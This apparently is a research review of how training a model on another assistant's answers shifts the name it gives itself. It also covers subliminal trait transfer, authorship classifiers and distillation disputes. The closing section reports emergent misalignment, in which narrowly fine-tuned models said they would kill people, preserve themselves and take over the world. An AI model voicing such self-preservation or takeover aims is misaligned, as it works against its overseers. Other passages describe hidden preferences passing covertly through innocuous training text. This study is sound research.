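| Change to the experiment | Inference about the author | Subliminal learning | Easier solution |
|---|---|---|---|
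| The student comes from an unrelated model family | The new name still appears | The new name disappears | The new name can still appear |
| An unrelated model rewrites the answers but keeps their recognisable manner | The new name still appears | The new name disappears or weakens | The new name can still appear |
| The style is new and belongs to nobody in the pretraining text | The style changes and little else does | Traits of the teacher still transfer if the starting weights match | Other traits move wherever they share weights with style |
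| Two students learned in pretraining that the same style belongs to different speakers | Each student takes the name of the speaker it read about | Both move toward the same teacher | No particular reason for the names to differ |

The open models that began to call themselves Claude did not start from Claude's weights, which counts against subliminal learning in its original form, though not quite conclusively. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects, as everyday questions do. Answers to such a range of questions may contain more readable signs of the teacher's character, so inference about the author could explain that transfer too. Rewriting the answers while preserving their style would help to check this.

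Requesting the style in the training prompt, a version of inoculation prompting, also seems like a good test. Any capable assistant would write in Claude's style if told to, so the answers would be weaker evidence of who is speaking, and the persona selection model predicts that the model's stated name would change less. But changing the system prompt between training and testing can also remove subliminal transfer, so the experimenter would need a control prompt of the same length that doesn't explain the style.

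Surface features such as response length can also mislead experimenters. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but a difference in response length largely explained the quick recovery. A student model that adopts a new name only when its answers are as long as the training answers may have linked the name to length. An experimenter who tests at only one length would miss this.

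All these explanations have supporters in the case of emergent misalignment, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet test them against one another. For style and identity, the pretraining experiment in the table's last row is the most informative, because it changes which assistant a style is associated with without changing the style. A researcher would train two small models on the same documents, but with two assistants' names swapped throughout one model's copy, then fine-tune both on the same answers, which contain no names. If the names the models adopt are also swapped, the association between style and speaker in the pretraining text must have determined which name each model took.

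## Does learning another model's writing style change a model's stated identity?

It sometimes does, but the stylistic features that a reader or classifier would notice may not be the cause. Most of the evidence comes from two linked experiments from 2026. The teacher experiment, which produced the open models that called themselves Claude, fine-tuned students on ordinary answers from six assistants. Many students then identified themselves as the assistant that had written their training answers. The imitation experiment fine-tuned students on answers that one assistant had written in the style of another. The students picked up part of the imitated style, but on average they became no more likely to claim the imitated assistant's name.

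### Training on six assistants' answers

The questions in the teacher experiment came from No Robots, a public set of everyday requests with answers by human writers. The researchers dropped requests that came with a system message or asked for chatbot role-play, and had six teacher models answer the rest: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. A pattern filter then removed the question-answer pairs that mentioned a model, a laboratory or AI. These were about 1.2% of the pairs, and the mention was usually in the question. The researchers kept the first 1,000 remaining pairs for each teacher and used the human answers as the control.

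The training was light, using LoRA at rank 8 and one pass through the data in batches of 64 examples, for a total of 16 weight updates. The researchers then asked each student 22 identity questions, eight times each and without a system prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini classified the 176 answers. The table gives the results for OLMo-3-32B, a base model whose developer publishes its pretraining text.

| Teacher | Name counted | Before training | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
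|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

The student named Claude in 93 of 176 answers after training on Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 5 of 176 after training on human answers. Asked "who do you work for lol", the copy trained on human answers said it was an AI and didn't have a job. The copy trained on Sonnet 4's answers named Anthropic in seven of eight attempts, and the copy trained on GPT-4o's named OpenAI in seven of eight. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on this student.

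In the GPT row, human answers alone raised GPT claims by 20 points, so GPT-4o's answers seem to add 45 points compared with the untrained model but only 25 compared with the human control. The model trained on human answers named some AI more often, in 62.5% of answers instead of 50.0%, and GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51.1% to 72.7%. Nothing in the human writers' style points to GPT. More likely, OLMo associates answering requests helpfully with ChatGPT, the assistant discussed most in its training data. *who do llms self identify as*, which put short identity questions to 190 models, similarly reports that after ChatGPT's release, virtually any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. When OLMo's own instruction-tuned versions give a wrong name, it is still almost always ChatGPT.

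### What the student had read about assistants

The researchers repeated the experiment on nine base models, and the effect was larger in those with more recent pretraining text. After training on GPT-4o's answers, every base model except Pythia, whose pretraining text is older than ChatGPT, claimed to be GPT significantly more often. Claude's name transferred only to later models, and Gemini's only to Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

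To find out why, the researchers counted model names in the pretraining collections that some developers publish. The collection for OLMo-3 mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, a ratio of about 950 to 1, and it covers a wider range of models than older collections do. The counts are rough because "Claude" can also refer to a painter and "Gemini" to a constellation. Some of the documents are conversations. In one from Dolma, an earlier collection, a user asks why anyone should take an interest in Claude, and a speaker labelled "Claude" lists reasons. A model trained on pages like this is exposed to the style and the name together, which is necessary for it to infer the author from the style.

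The scarcity of DeepSeek's name would explain why its answers barely affected OLMo. The newer teachers, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, generally passed on their names less than GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 did. The researchers similarly suggest this may be because the newer teachers' prose has become less like the ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 prose that is common in the students' pretraining text. OLMo-3-32B doesn't fit this explanation well, because Sonnet 5 affected it as much as Sonnet 4 did.

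Students also tended to give the right name but the wrong version. After one pass of training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large Qwen model introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only 13 answers across all the fine-tuned models named Claude 4, and 12 of those came from that same Qwen model. One would expect this if a student matched the style to a kind of writer from its earlier training and took the name from there too. Even unmodified assistants have trouble giving their version. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports that recent Claude and OpenAI models, when asked without a system prompt which model they were, could identify their family but not their version.

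The trend with date doesn't prove that pretraining text about assistants causes the effect. Newer base models differ from older ones in many other ways. Size also seems to matter, since OLMo-3-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shifted more than smaller models from the same families. The two Qwen3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen before any fine-tuning, so Alibaba may have included text about the model's identity in the pretraining data.

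Results were much less consistent across ten models that had already been post-trained. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, claimed to be GPT more often but took on no other name, and a model called Inkling shifted only when trained on Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B shifted most. Post-training probably accounts for some of this variation. Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B both shifted much more as base models than as post-trained assistants, which suggests that training a model firmly on its own name can help it keep that name after training on 1,000 answers about other things.

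The experiment measured which names the students gave but not their writing style, so it is unclear whether the students that kept their own names failed to learn the teacher's style or learned it without adopting the teacher's name.

### Rewriting Claude as a caveman

To separate the effect of Claude's style from that of its content, the researchers retrained the three post-trained models that had shifted most after training on Sonnet 4's answers, this time using a rewritten version of those answers. GPT-4.1-mini turned each answer into "caveman" speech and removed the formatting. For example, a list of territories under bold headings became "Me talk place names by country", followed by short sentences such as "Brazil have many cities".

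In two of the three students, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.1, whose claims to be Claude rose by 66 points after training on Sonnet 4's original answers and still rose by 28 after training on the caveman version. The researchers concluded that the name transfers mainly through style, and that DeepSeek also responds to the answers' content.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports. Rewriting Claude's answers as caveman speech removed qualifications and nuance along with the bullet points, so it changed some of the content as well as the style. It also meant that GPT-4.1-mini chose the words instead of Claude. If students trained on the rewritten answers no longer claim to be Claude, the reason may be the loss of Claude's style or the fact that Claude didn't write the sentences. The transcripts are public, so anyone could count how often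 the caveman students claimed to be GPT. An increase would suggest that GPT-4.1-mini's wording had affected their stated identity.

The three students were chosen because they had the largest shifts in a single training run, which tends to select lucky runs as well as susceptible models. A second run on the original answers would probably have given smaller effects. But luck probably doesn't explain why the effect falls almost to zero in two models.

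### Claude's name without Claude's opinions

The researchers ran one test of whether a model that adopts Claude's name also adopts its values. They used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers before training, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on Claude's. They asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. A judge classified each answer as asserting the Chinese government's position, refusing, giving both sides or criticising the government.

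Every fine-tuned copy of Qwen asserted the Chinese government's position significantly more often than Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which almost never did. The copy trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested".

This rules out the possibility that the copy fully adopted Claude's stance, but a partial shift would be harder to see. The copy claimed to be Claude 36 points more often than the control trained on human answers. If its opinions had shifted by the same amount, roughly a third of its answers would have changed, and it would still have sounded far closer to Beijing's position than Claude does. Comparing its answers with the control's could reveal such a shift. The political answers also don't show which name the model would have given in the same conversation.

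Qwen may be an unusually resistant model to test this on. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* describes a study that assigned names to seven models in a one-line system prompt and asked them about six topics that China restricts. Qwen3-235B, an older relative of the Qwen model in the teacher experiment, gave no uncensored answers under any name. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, went from 17% uncensored answers to 85% when the prompt called it Claude. Much of that increase seems to come from the developer's stated origin, since GLM gave 62–81% uncensored answers when the prompt described its developer as Western and 27% when it placed the developer in Beijing. Prompting a model differs from fine-tuning it, but GLM would be a better student for a repeat of the opinion test.

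The same study found a model that used Claude's name without much of Claude's style. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, called itself Claude in four of ten runs with an empty system prompt. In scenarios that rewarded lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its responses with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for Kimi. The researchers picked these phrases by hand, so the comparison is exploratory. Three days later, Kimi did not call itself Claude in any of 40 further attempts, which suggests that Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

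### One assistant imitating another

In the teacher experiment, each model wrote answers in its own style. In the imitation experiment, one model, the producer, tried to imitate the style of another, the target. If Gemini writes in Claude's style, Gemini is the producer and Claude is the target, and a student trained on the text might call itself either Gemini or Claude.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each imitated the other two. The researchers chose these older models because they had passed on their names more readily. One kind of prompt told the imitating model to answer as if it were ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, without mentioning that name. The other showed it three anonymous answers by the target model and asked it to respond as that assistant would. The researchers then trained three students, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, separately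 on each combination of imitator, target and prompt type, for a total of 36 fine-tunes. Each fine-tune used the same light training, followed by the same 22 identity questions.

The researchers also trained students on each producer's normal answers. This is a better control than human answers because it keeps the producer the same and changes only the imitation.

Two classifiers, trained on 3,000 normal answers from the three teachers, were used to check whether the imitation had worked. The simpler one uses character sequences, punctuation, formatting and length, and it identified the source of 76.3% of answers it had not trained on. The other, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, can also use context and identified 82.1%. Guessing would give 33%. By the DeBERTa classifier's scores, imitation moved the producers' answers an average of 13.71 points toward the target.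 The shift was 21.22 points with three anonymous examples and 6.21 with a name, presumably because examples provide more to copy.

The students then answered 100 neutral requests outside their training data. Their writing had moved 10.64 points toward the target, about three-quarters as far as their training answers had. It moved further when the producer imitated the target better. Claims to be the target rose by only 0.28 points, with a 95% interval from −1.62 to +2.18. Claims to be the producer were 17.7 points above the human control, compared with 17.1 after training on the producer's normal answers. The coupling, which is the change in claims to be the target divided by the change in style, was about 0.03, and only about 0.2 at the top of the interval.

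However, the students imitated the target's style only partially, and DeBERTa still attributed their writing mainly to the producer in 35 of the 36 cases. Going by DeBERTa's accuracy, a complete switch from the producer's writing to the target's would move its score by about 70 points, so the students had gone roughly 15% of the way. Training on a model's normal answers raised claims to be that model by 17.1 points on average. If these claims rose in proportion to the change in style, claims to be the target should have risen by about 2.6 points. The upper end of the observed interval is 2.18 points, so the experiment only narrowly excludes a proportional link.

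The average also includes 12 fine-tunes, out of 36, in which imitating the target model's style can't be expected to make the student adopt the target's name, because training on the target's normal answers didn't do so either. GPT-OSS rarely called itself Claude or Gemini even after training on those models' normal answers, and Qwen called itself GPT 25 points less often after training on GPT-4o's normal answers than after training on human ones.

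The one result that the researchers repeated has the same problem. Gemini's imitation of GPT from anonymous examples was the closest of all, shifting its answers by 37.5 points. Over three training runs for each student, the students' writing moved 30.5 points toward GPT, while GPT claims changed by −2.46 points (interval −6.34 to +1.41). This is the clearest separation of style from name in either experiment, but one of the three students was Qwen, and training Qwen on GPT's own answers had lowered its GPT claims.

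### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the fairest test, because all three teachers' normal answers had made it claim their names more often. Its stated name followed the target only when Gemini was the producer. In that case, its claims shifted from producer to target by 18.5 points (p = 0.012), and the shift was 28.4 points when a prompt told Gemini to answer as Claude. The average shift across all three producers was 4.8 points, so GPT-4o and Claude averaged about −2.

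Even in DeepSeek, stated identity didn't track writing style. Anonymous examples moved its writing further toward Claude's than the named prompt did (15.57 points against 10.96), but shifted its identity claims less (15.9 points against 28.4). The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may be sensitive to how Claude approaches a request, which Gemini can reproduce when told whom to imitate. That would fit the caveman test, where DeepSeek kept much of its tendency to call itself Claude after the prose no longer resembled Claude's. But there were nine combinations of student and producer, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.012 about one time in ten.

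The fall in Qwen's GPT claims casts doubt on all the individual results. In the teacher experiment, the same base model called itself GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. In the follow-up, which used newly generated answers, a new training run and a different judge, it called itself GPT less often and Qwen more often. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal. Across the nine combinations of student and teacher, the two experiments' results correlate at 0.825, so the overall pattern held up, but any single result in either experiment could still be wrong by tens of points.

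### What the producer may leave behind

The caveman test suggests that the name a student states depends on style, but the imitation experiment suggests that a student can learn a style without the name. These could both be true if the name depends on traces of the original writer left in the text. Rewriting text in caveman style removes nearly everything recognisable about that writer, whereas an imitator changes the features it associates with its target and keeps many of its own habits.

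These traces needn't be hidden. The students' writing still looked mostly like the producer's, so a model that inferred the author from the writing would pick the producer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a normal Gemini answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from Gemini as from Claude, and that imitating Claude lowers this to 1.05. After 80 independent answers, the odds favour Gemini by about 50 to 1 instead of 2,000 to 1. Each answer is much less typical of Gemini, but Gemini is still clearly the more likely author. On this account, the stated name would change only once the imitation was good enough to make the target more likely than the producer.

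But the real students weren't that certain about their names. If they had been weighing evidence about the producer, weaker evidence should have lowered their claims to be the producer, but these claims rose by 0.6 points. However, the results differed slightly between the two kinds of prompt. Claims to be the producer were 15.7 points above the human control after the closer, example-based imitations and 19.7 points above it after the weaker, named ones. This is consistent with visible style mattering, but the difference is too small to rely on.

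There is also weak evidence that students pick up a clue the classifiers miss. The researchers told each producer to answer as its own family, so GPT-4o, for example, answered "as ChatGPT". Students trained on these answers claimed the producer's name 5.9 points more often than students trained on its normal answers, with increases in seven of nine combinations. The interval runs from −0.7 to +12.6 points, so the increase may be due to chance. DeBERTa recognised the producers' prose no better than before.

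Nobody has identified such a clue, but sentence structure is a reasonable candidate. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify which of several teacher models had trained a given student. Syntactic templates, which are patterns of sentence structure more abstract than the wording, gave a fairly strong signal. Text similarity and the probability each teacher assigned to the student's output were not enough. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also found that students reproduce their teacher's syntactic patterns, even when formatting markers are removed from the training data. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering surface and vocabulary cues weakens a model's fingerprint without erasing it.

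Grammar could be the missing clue, because a model that borrows another's tone and headings could easily keep its own sentence patterns, while caveman speech would remove them. But none of these studies tested whether sentence patterns affect the name a student model gives for itself, and the clue could equally be something about the content.

A model that rewrites a text may also add traces of its own preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases picked up the teacher's preferences, even though the sentences were unrelated to them. Two of the five preferences transferred strongly. Teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, so shared starting weights could explain this, as in the original work on subliminal learning. *subliminal learning across models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text can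 also pass positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan from one model family to an unrelated one.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) shows something similar within a conversation, without any training. One model continued a conversation after a second model had rewritten the earlier turns in the second model's style. The reply's style moved toward the rewriter's, and the odds of the rewriter being identified as the reply's author rose about sevenfold, or threefold when rewrites that had lost content were excluded. The experiment measured the reply's style, not the name the model gave. It also can't separate producer from target, because the rewriter supplied both the style and the words.

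A more direct test would have Claude write the caveman answers itself, so that the style belonged to no known assistant but the producer was still Claude. If students continued to call themselves Claude, the answers must still contain some clue to their producer. If they stopped, GPT-4.1-mini's part in the original rewriting would no longer be a plausible explanation. The opposite test would have another model imitate Claude so closely that the classifiers attributed most of its answers to Claude. If students trained on those answers still took that model's name, the visible features of style could hardly be responsible.

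### How firm the results are

The teacher experiment trained each student once per dataset and didn't tune the learning rate. Its larger effects, such as the 50-point rise in OLMo's Claude claims, are far too big to be chance variation from sampling 176 answers, but the experiment didn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The imitation experiment repeated only its clearest case and covered three student families, which the researchers chose because they had responded very differently in the teacher experiment.

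The comparison with the human control may also overstate how often students learn a new name. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS both name themselves often before fine-tuning, and training on human answers strongly suppresses this, while training on AI-written answers suppresses it less. Some of the 17.7-point excess in claims to be the producer may therefore come from names the students already used. GPT-OSS is the clearest example, because GPT is both its own family name and the name of one of its teachers. The 0.28-point figure for the target is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the human control.

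The imitation experiment is the closest thing to a replication of the teacher experiment, but its own main result has not been replicated. The nearest later work, *Imprinting* (2026), concerns behaviour rather than names. Its researchers made one version of a teacher more willing to go along with harm and another less willing, then trained students only on the teachers' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. Every dataset used the same questions, and none contained harmful requests or refusals. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can shift a student's behaviour. A similar design could test stated identity. Two copies of one teacher, trained to give different names but otherwise alike, could answer the same 1,000 everyday questions, and a student could be trained on each set of answers. If the students took different names, the teachers' stated identities must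 have affected answers that never mention them.

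## Can style or a stated name show which model wrote a text?

People try to recognise models from their prose, and style is often good evidence of which model produced a text, but it is weaker evidence of whose writing that model learned from. A stated name is weak evidence of both. Even so, when a new model calls itself Claude, some people conclude that its developer trained it on Claude's outputs, because training on another assistant's answers can change the name a model gives.

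### Recognising a model from its prose

One of the three classifiers in *Contagious Fingerprints* counts short sequences of words and characters and adds 43 measurements of length, punctuation, formatting and vocabulary. In training, it learns a weight for each feature and each model. If one assistant uses bold headings far more than the others, bold headings get a large positive weight for that assistant. To classify a new text, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results for each model and converts the totals into probabilities, so many weak clues can add up to a confident answer. Shuffling the words in a text leaves its word counts unchanged, which helps explain why shuffling barely reduced the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier.

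Such a classifier can only choose among the models it was trained to recognize. If a different model wrote the text, it will pick whichever of those models the text most resembles.

General-purpose models can now identify a text's source without special training or a list of candidates. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories and asked other models who had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight laboratories, accuracy was at most 35%. The judging models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

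Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may explain these mistakes. But a judge model trained on far more text from Claude than from Kimi would also tend to guess Claude. In the same study, Opus 5.5 correctly identified the author of 92% of stories by human authors it described as very familiar, but of less than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. Familiarity could matter just as much for AI authors.

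Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude also depends on which feature one measures. K3 may write stories like Claude's, but its punctuation may be closer to GPT's. The study *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* found few of Claude's typical honesty phrases in K3's answers. In scenarios that rewarded lying, it also found em-dashes in 95% of K3's responses and 92% of GPT-5.2's, but in none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

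A model asked to imitate someone usually still shows its own habits. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, each chosen for a consistent style. Most models' texts differed clearly from the human reviews on a measure of authorship style. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human authors reuse each other's wording.

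### Continuing another model's conversation

A model's style also depends on what is already in the conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, one model answered the first four turns of a conversation and another took over at the fifth. The opening model was Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Each was paired with five continuing models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three open models, and a cheaper model from the opening model's developer. The experiment tested all ten pairs using 140 different opening requests. In the control conversations, the continuing model had written all the earlier answers itself. The user's messages were the same in both conditions because a small model had written the later ones in advance.

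The takeover moved the continuing model's reply 6.52 logits toward the opening model's style (interval 5.93 to 7.11). A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 6.52 logits multiplies the odds by about 680. If the classifier had given the opening model a 0.1% chance of having written the reply, a shift of this size would raise that chance to about 40%. The shift is still smaller than the difference of 15–24 logits between two models' original answers in another part of the study.

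The experimenter then rewrote the earlier answers to find out what the continuing model was picking up:

| Change to the earlier answers | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna restated them | The shift shrank by 2.73 logits |
| Qwen2.5-7B restated them | The shift shrank by 4.33 logits |
| The continuing model restated them in its own style (open models only) | The shift shrank by 3.61 logits |
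| A third model restated them in its style | The reply moved 1.96 logits toward the third model |

The last row is the best evidence that style matters, because a continuing model that returned to its usual manner on seeing its own writing wouldn't shift toward a third model. The effect falls to 1.14 logits without the rewrites most likely to have lost content. Verbatim copying explains very little of the shift, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation and masking them left the shift unchanged. Formatting explains more when both models come from the same developer. Removing it accounted for 63% of the shift in those pairs, compared with 23% for the open models.

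Six turns after the takeover, the shift was still 6.24 logits. The appendix describes a decline over the first turn or two, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, but it also reports an effect that lasts to turn 12. The effect seems to last because the opening model's answers remain in the conversation. When the experimenter replaced those answers after the takeover with the continuing model's own restatements, most of the lasting effect disappeared in the open models.

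The effect varied too much in size to expect a 680-fold change in every conversation. When Sonnet and Sol took over from an open model, they shifted by 3.98 and 0.21 logits respectively, while open models shifted by 6.8–12.9. When real users' messages replaced scripted ones, the shift fell from 8.41 to 4.37 logits in one pair and from 8.06 to 2.35 in another.

"Identity" in the paper's subtitle means the classifier's label for a text, not the name a model states. Some habits didn't follow the borrowed style. When the experimenter interrupted the conversation to ask for coin flips and random digits, the answers still identified the model continuing the conversation every time. But these habits can change over a long conversation. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a new conversation, but chose 7 77% of the time after a long conversation of its own.

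### Asking the model for its name

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a system prompt made every continuing model claim to be the opening model. In the study of assigned names, models accepted another model's name at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 pairings of model and name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten runs. Kimi K3 accepted the name Claude in only five of ten, although it had called itself Claude in four of ten runs without any prompt.

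*Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models without a system prompt and found 36 or 38 (the post gives both figures) that gave another model's name at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in response to one prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. *who do llms self identify as*, which used eight languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 also gave another model's name only in Chinese. Both Claude models made this error about as often through Anthropic's own service as through a reseller, so a reseller secretly substituting another model can't explain it.

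Qwen2.5 models often gave a wrong name for themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish, but never in Chinese. *Data Explorer*, the model vendor ZenMux's own test data, shows that hy3-preview named itself correctly 98.2% of the time in simplified Chinese but only 0.9% in French. This is probably because developers train the model to give its own name most thoroughly in their main language, and in other languages it gives the names of assistants it has read about in those languages. The wording of the question can also matter, as Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that most of Kimi K3's claims to be Claude came in response to a single phrasing.

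The STEMMA evaluation of August 2026 shows how much a prompt's wording can change the result. Krishna and Jain wrote 12 indirect prompts, ran each ten times and followed evasive answers with up to three increasingly direct questions. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite never made an outright false claim on seven of the prompts, but made one every time on two others. In one of those two, a user who had forgotten which model they were paying for simply asked its name so that they could find the right website. A different choice of prompts could have made the same model look completely reliable or consistently wrong.

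Newer versions also made far fewer outright false claims. The rate fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible reason. If they are right, a developer can train a model to stop giving the wrong name without changing the rest of the training data, so a correct name doesn't show that the model learned nothing from a rival. The figures are somewhat uncertain because another model judged every conversation, and a manual check of a sample found that it had sometimes confused outright claims with hedged ones.

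### From a name to a training source

Most of the wrong names in STEMMA were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Krishna and Jain regard this as a possible sign of distillation but describe their results as correlational. To judge how much a name reveals, we need to know how often a model would give it without having learned from the named assistant's answers.

In the teacher experiment, OLMo-3-32B named Claude in 52.8% of answers after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and in 2.8% after training on human ones, so training on Claude's text made that name roughly 19 times as likely. The same comparison for GPT gives 70.5% and 45.5%, a ratio of only about 1.5, probably because OLMo's training data contained more about ChatGPT than about any other assistant. As more text by and about Claude enters pretraining data, the name "Claude" should become weaker evidence too.

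OLMo's claims to be GPT also rule out the strong form of the inference, that a model can only have learned a name from the named assistant's outputs. The base model already made such claims, and fine-tuning on human-written answers made them more common. A developer who lightly tunes a model's tone could therefore accidentally lead it to identify itself as a rival's model.

A model's stated name can also come from its prompt, which users often can't see. *Some models don't identify with their official name* excluded 25 models because every available provider added hidden instructions. In *Forty Questions*, a service sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash listed, in its reasoning, an instruction that it was "trained by Google", but its replies named DeepSeek.

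In the reverse of the Kimi case, some users accused Anthropic of distilling Qwen after Claude Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen in Chinese. Kilo, a software vendor, argued on its blog that distillation would probably produce the same mistake every time, whereas Claude's answers varied between Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude. I don't think this argument works, because OLMo named Claude in only about half of its answers after training only on Claude's. Still, repeatedly giving the same wrong name is somewhat better evidence of distillation than giving many different ones. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, they named Claude about 95–100% of the time, whereas Perceptron Mk1 gave more than a dozen different wrong names.

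### The dispute over Kimi K3

Anthropic didn't rely on the names models give themselves when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of those exchanges, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Beijing had called such claims by American companies groundless, according to the same report.

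Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and screenshots of it calling itself Claude soon spread. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude* reports that on 21 July Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 came from distillation. He credited a new optimiser and two architectural changes. According to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of building a special platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and of using Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Moonshot denied the renewed accusations, according to a CNN report relayed by Antena 3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence.

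The two sides' main points could both be true. Account records could show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but not that it trained K3 on them. A better optimiser could explain much of K3's performance even if Claude's answers were also in the training data.

Greenblatt found a more specific clue when he supplied the start of an answer and K3 completed it with dated product codes such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models don't give these codes when describing themselves, so ordinary Claude conversations are an unlikely source. But developers write the codes in their software whenever they call Claude, so K3 could have learned them from public code, documentation or Moonshot's own records. The example also names Opus 4.5, while Kratsios's accusation was about Fable 5, though models that learn Claude's name from its answers often get the version wrong.

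Arbitrary habits unique to one version would be more useful. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that Claude models have favourite names for fictional characters, and that these change between releases. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 73% of responses to one prompt. An earlier favourite, "Elena Rodriguez", had disappeared from the tested versions by October 2025. Other researchers had already recovered "Elena Rodriguez" from a fine-tuned model without seeing its training data. If K3 shared many such habits with one Claude version, and comparable models trained on the same public text did not, distillation would be much more likely. The comparison is needed because Claude's stories are also on the web. Even then, only Moonshot's training records could show whether Moonshot had used Claude itself or had bought or downloaded a dataset that somebody else had generated with Claude.

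## Does training on a narrow behaviour also change values and self-description?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it was willing to kill people, wanted to preserve itself and aimed to take over the world. No such statements appeared in the training data, so the narrow training seemed to have changed both the model's values and its description of its own goals. This effect, called emergent misalignment, prompted much of the later work on how far a narrow behaviour spreads.

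How often narrow training leads to misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". To complete that sentence, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

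Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between the two copies, because fine-tuning on secure code also makes a model's answers somewhat worse. GPT-4o showed the original effect, rising 13.4 points on the unfinished sentences and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), but that correlation is based on 13 models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

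The misalignment also spread late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no statistically significant misalignment after 8 of 40 training steps, when it had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task in one run and all of it in the other. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task. But the model's values may have started to shift earlier, by an amount too small to reach significance.

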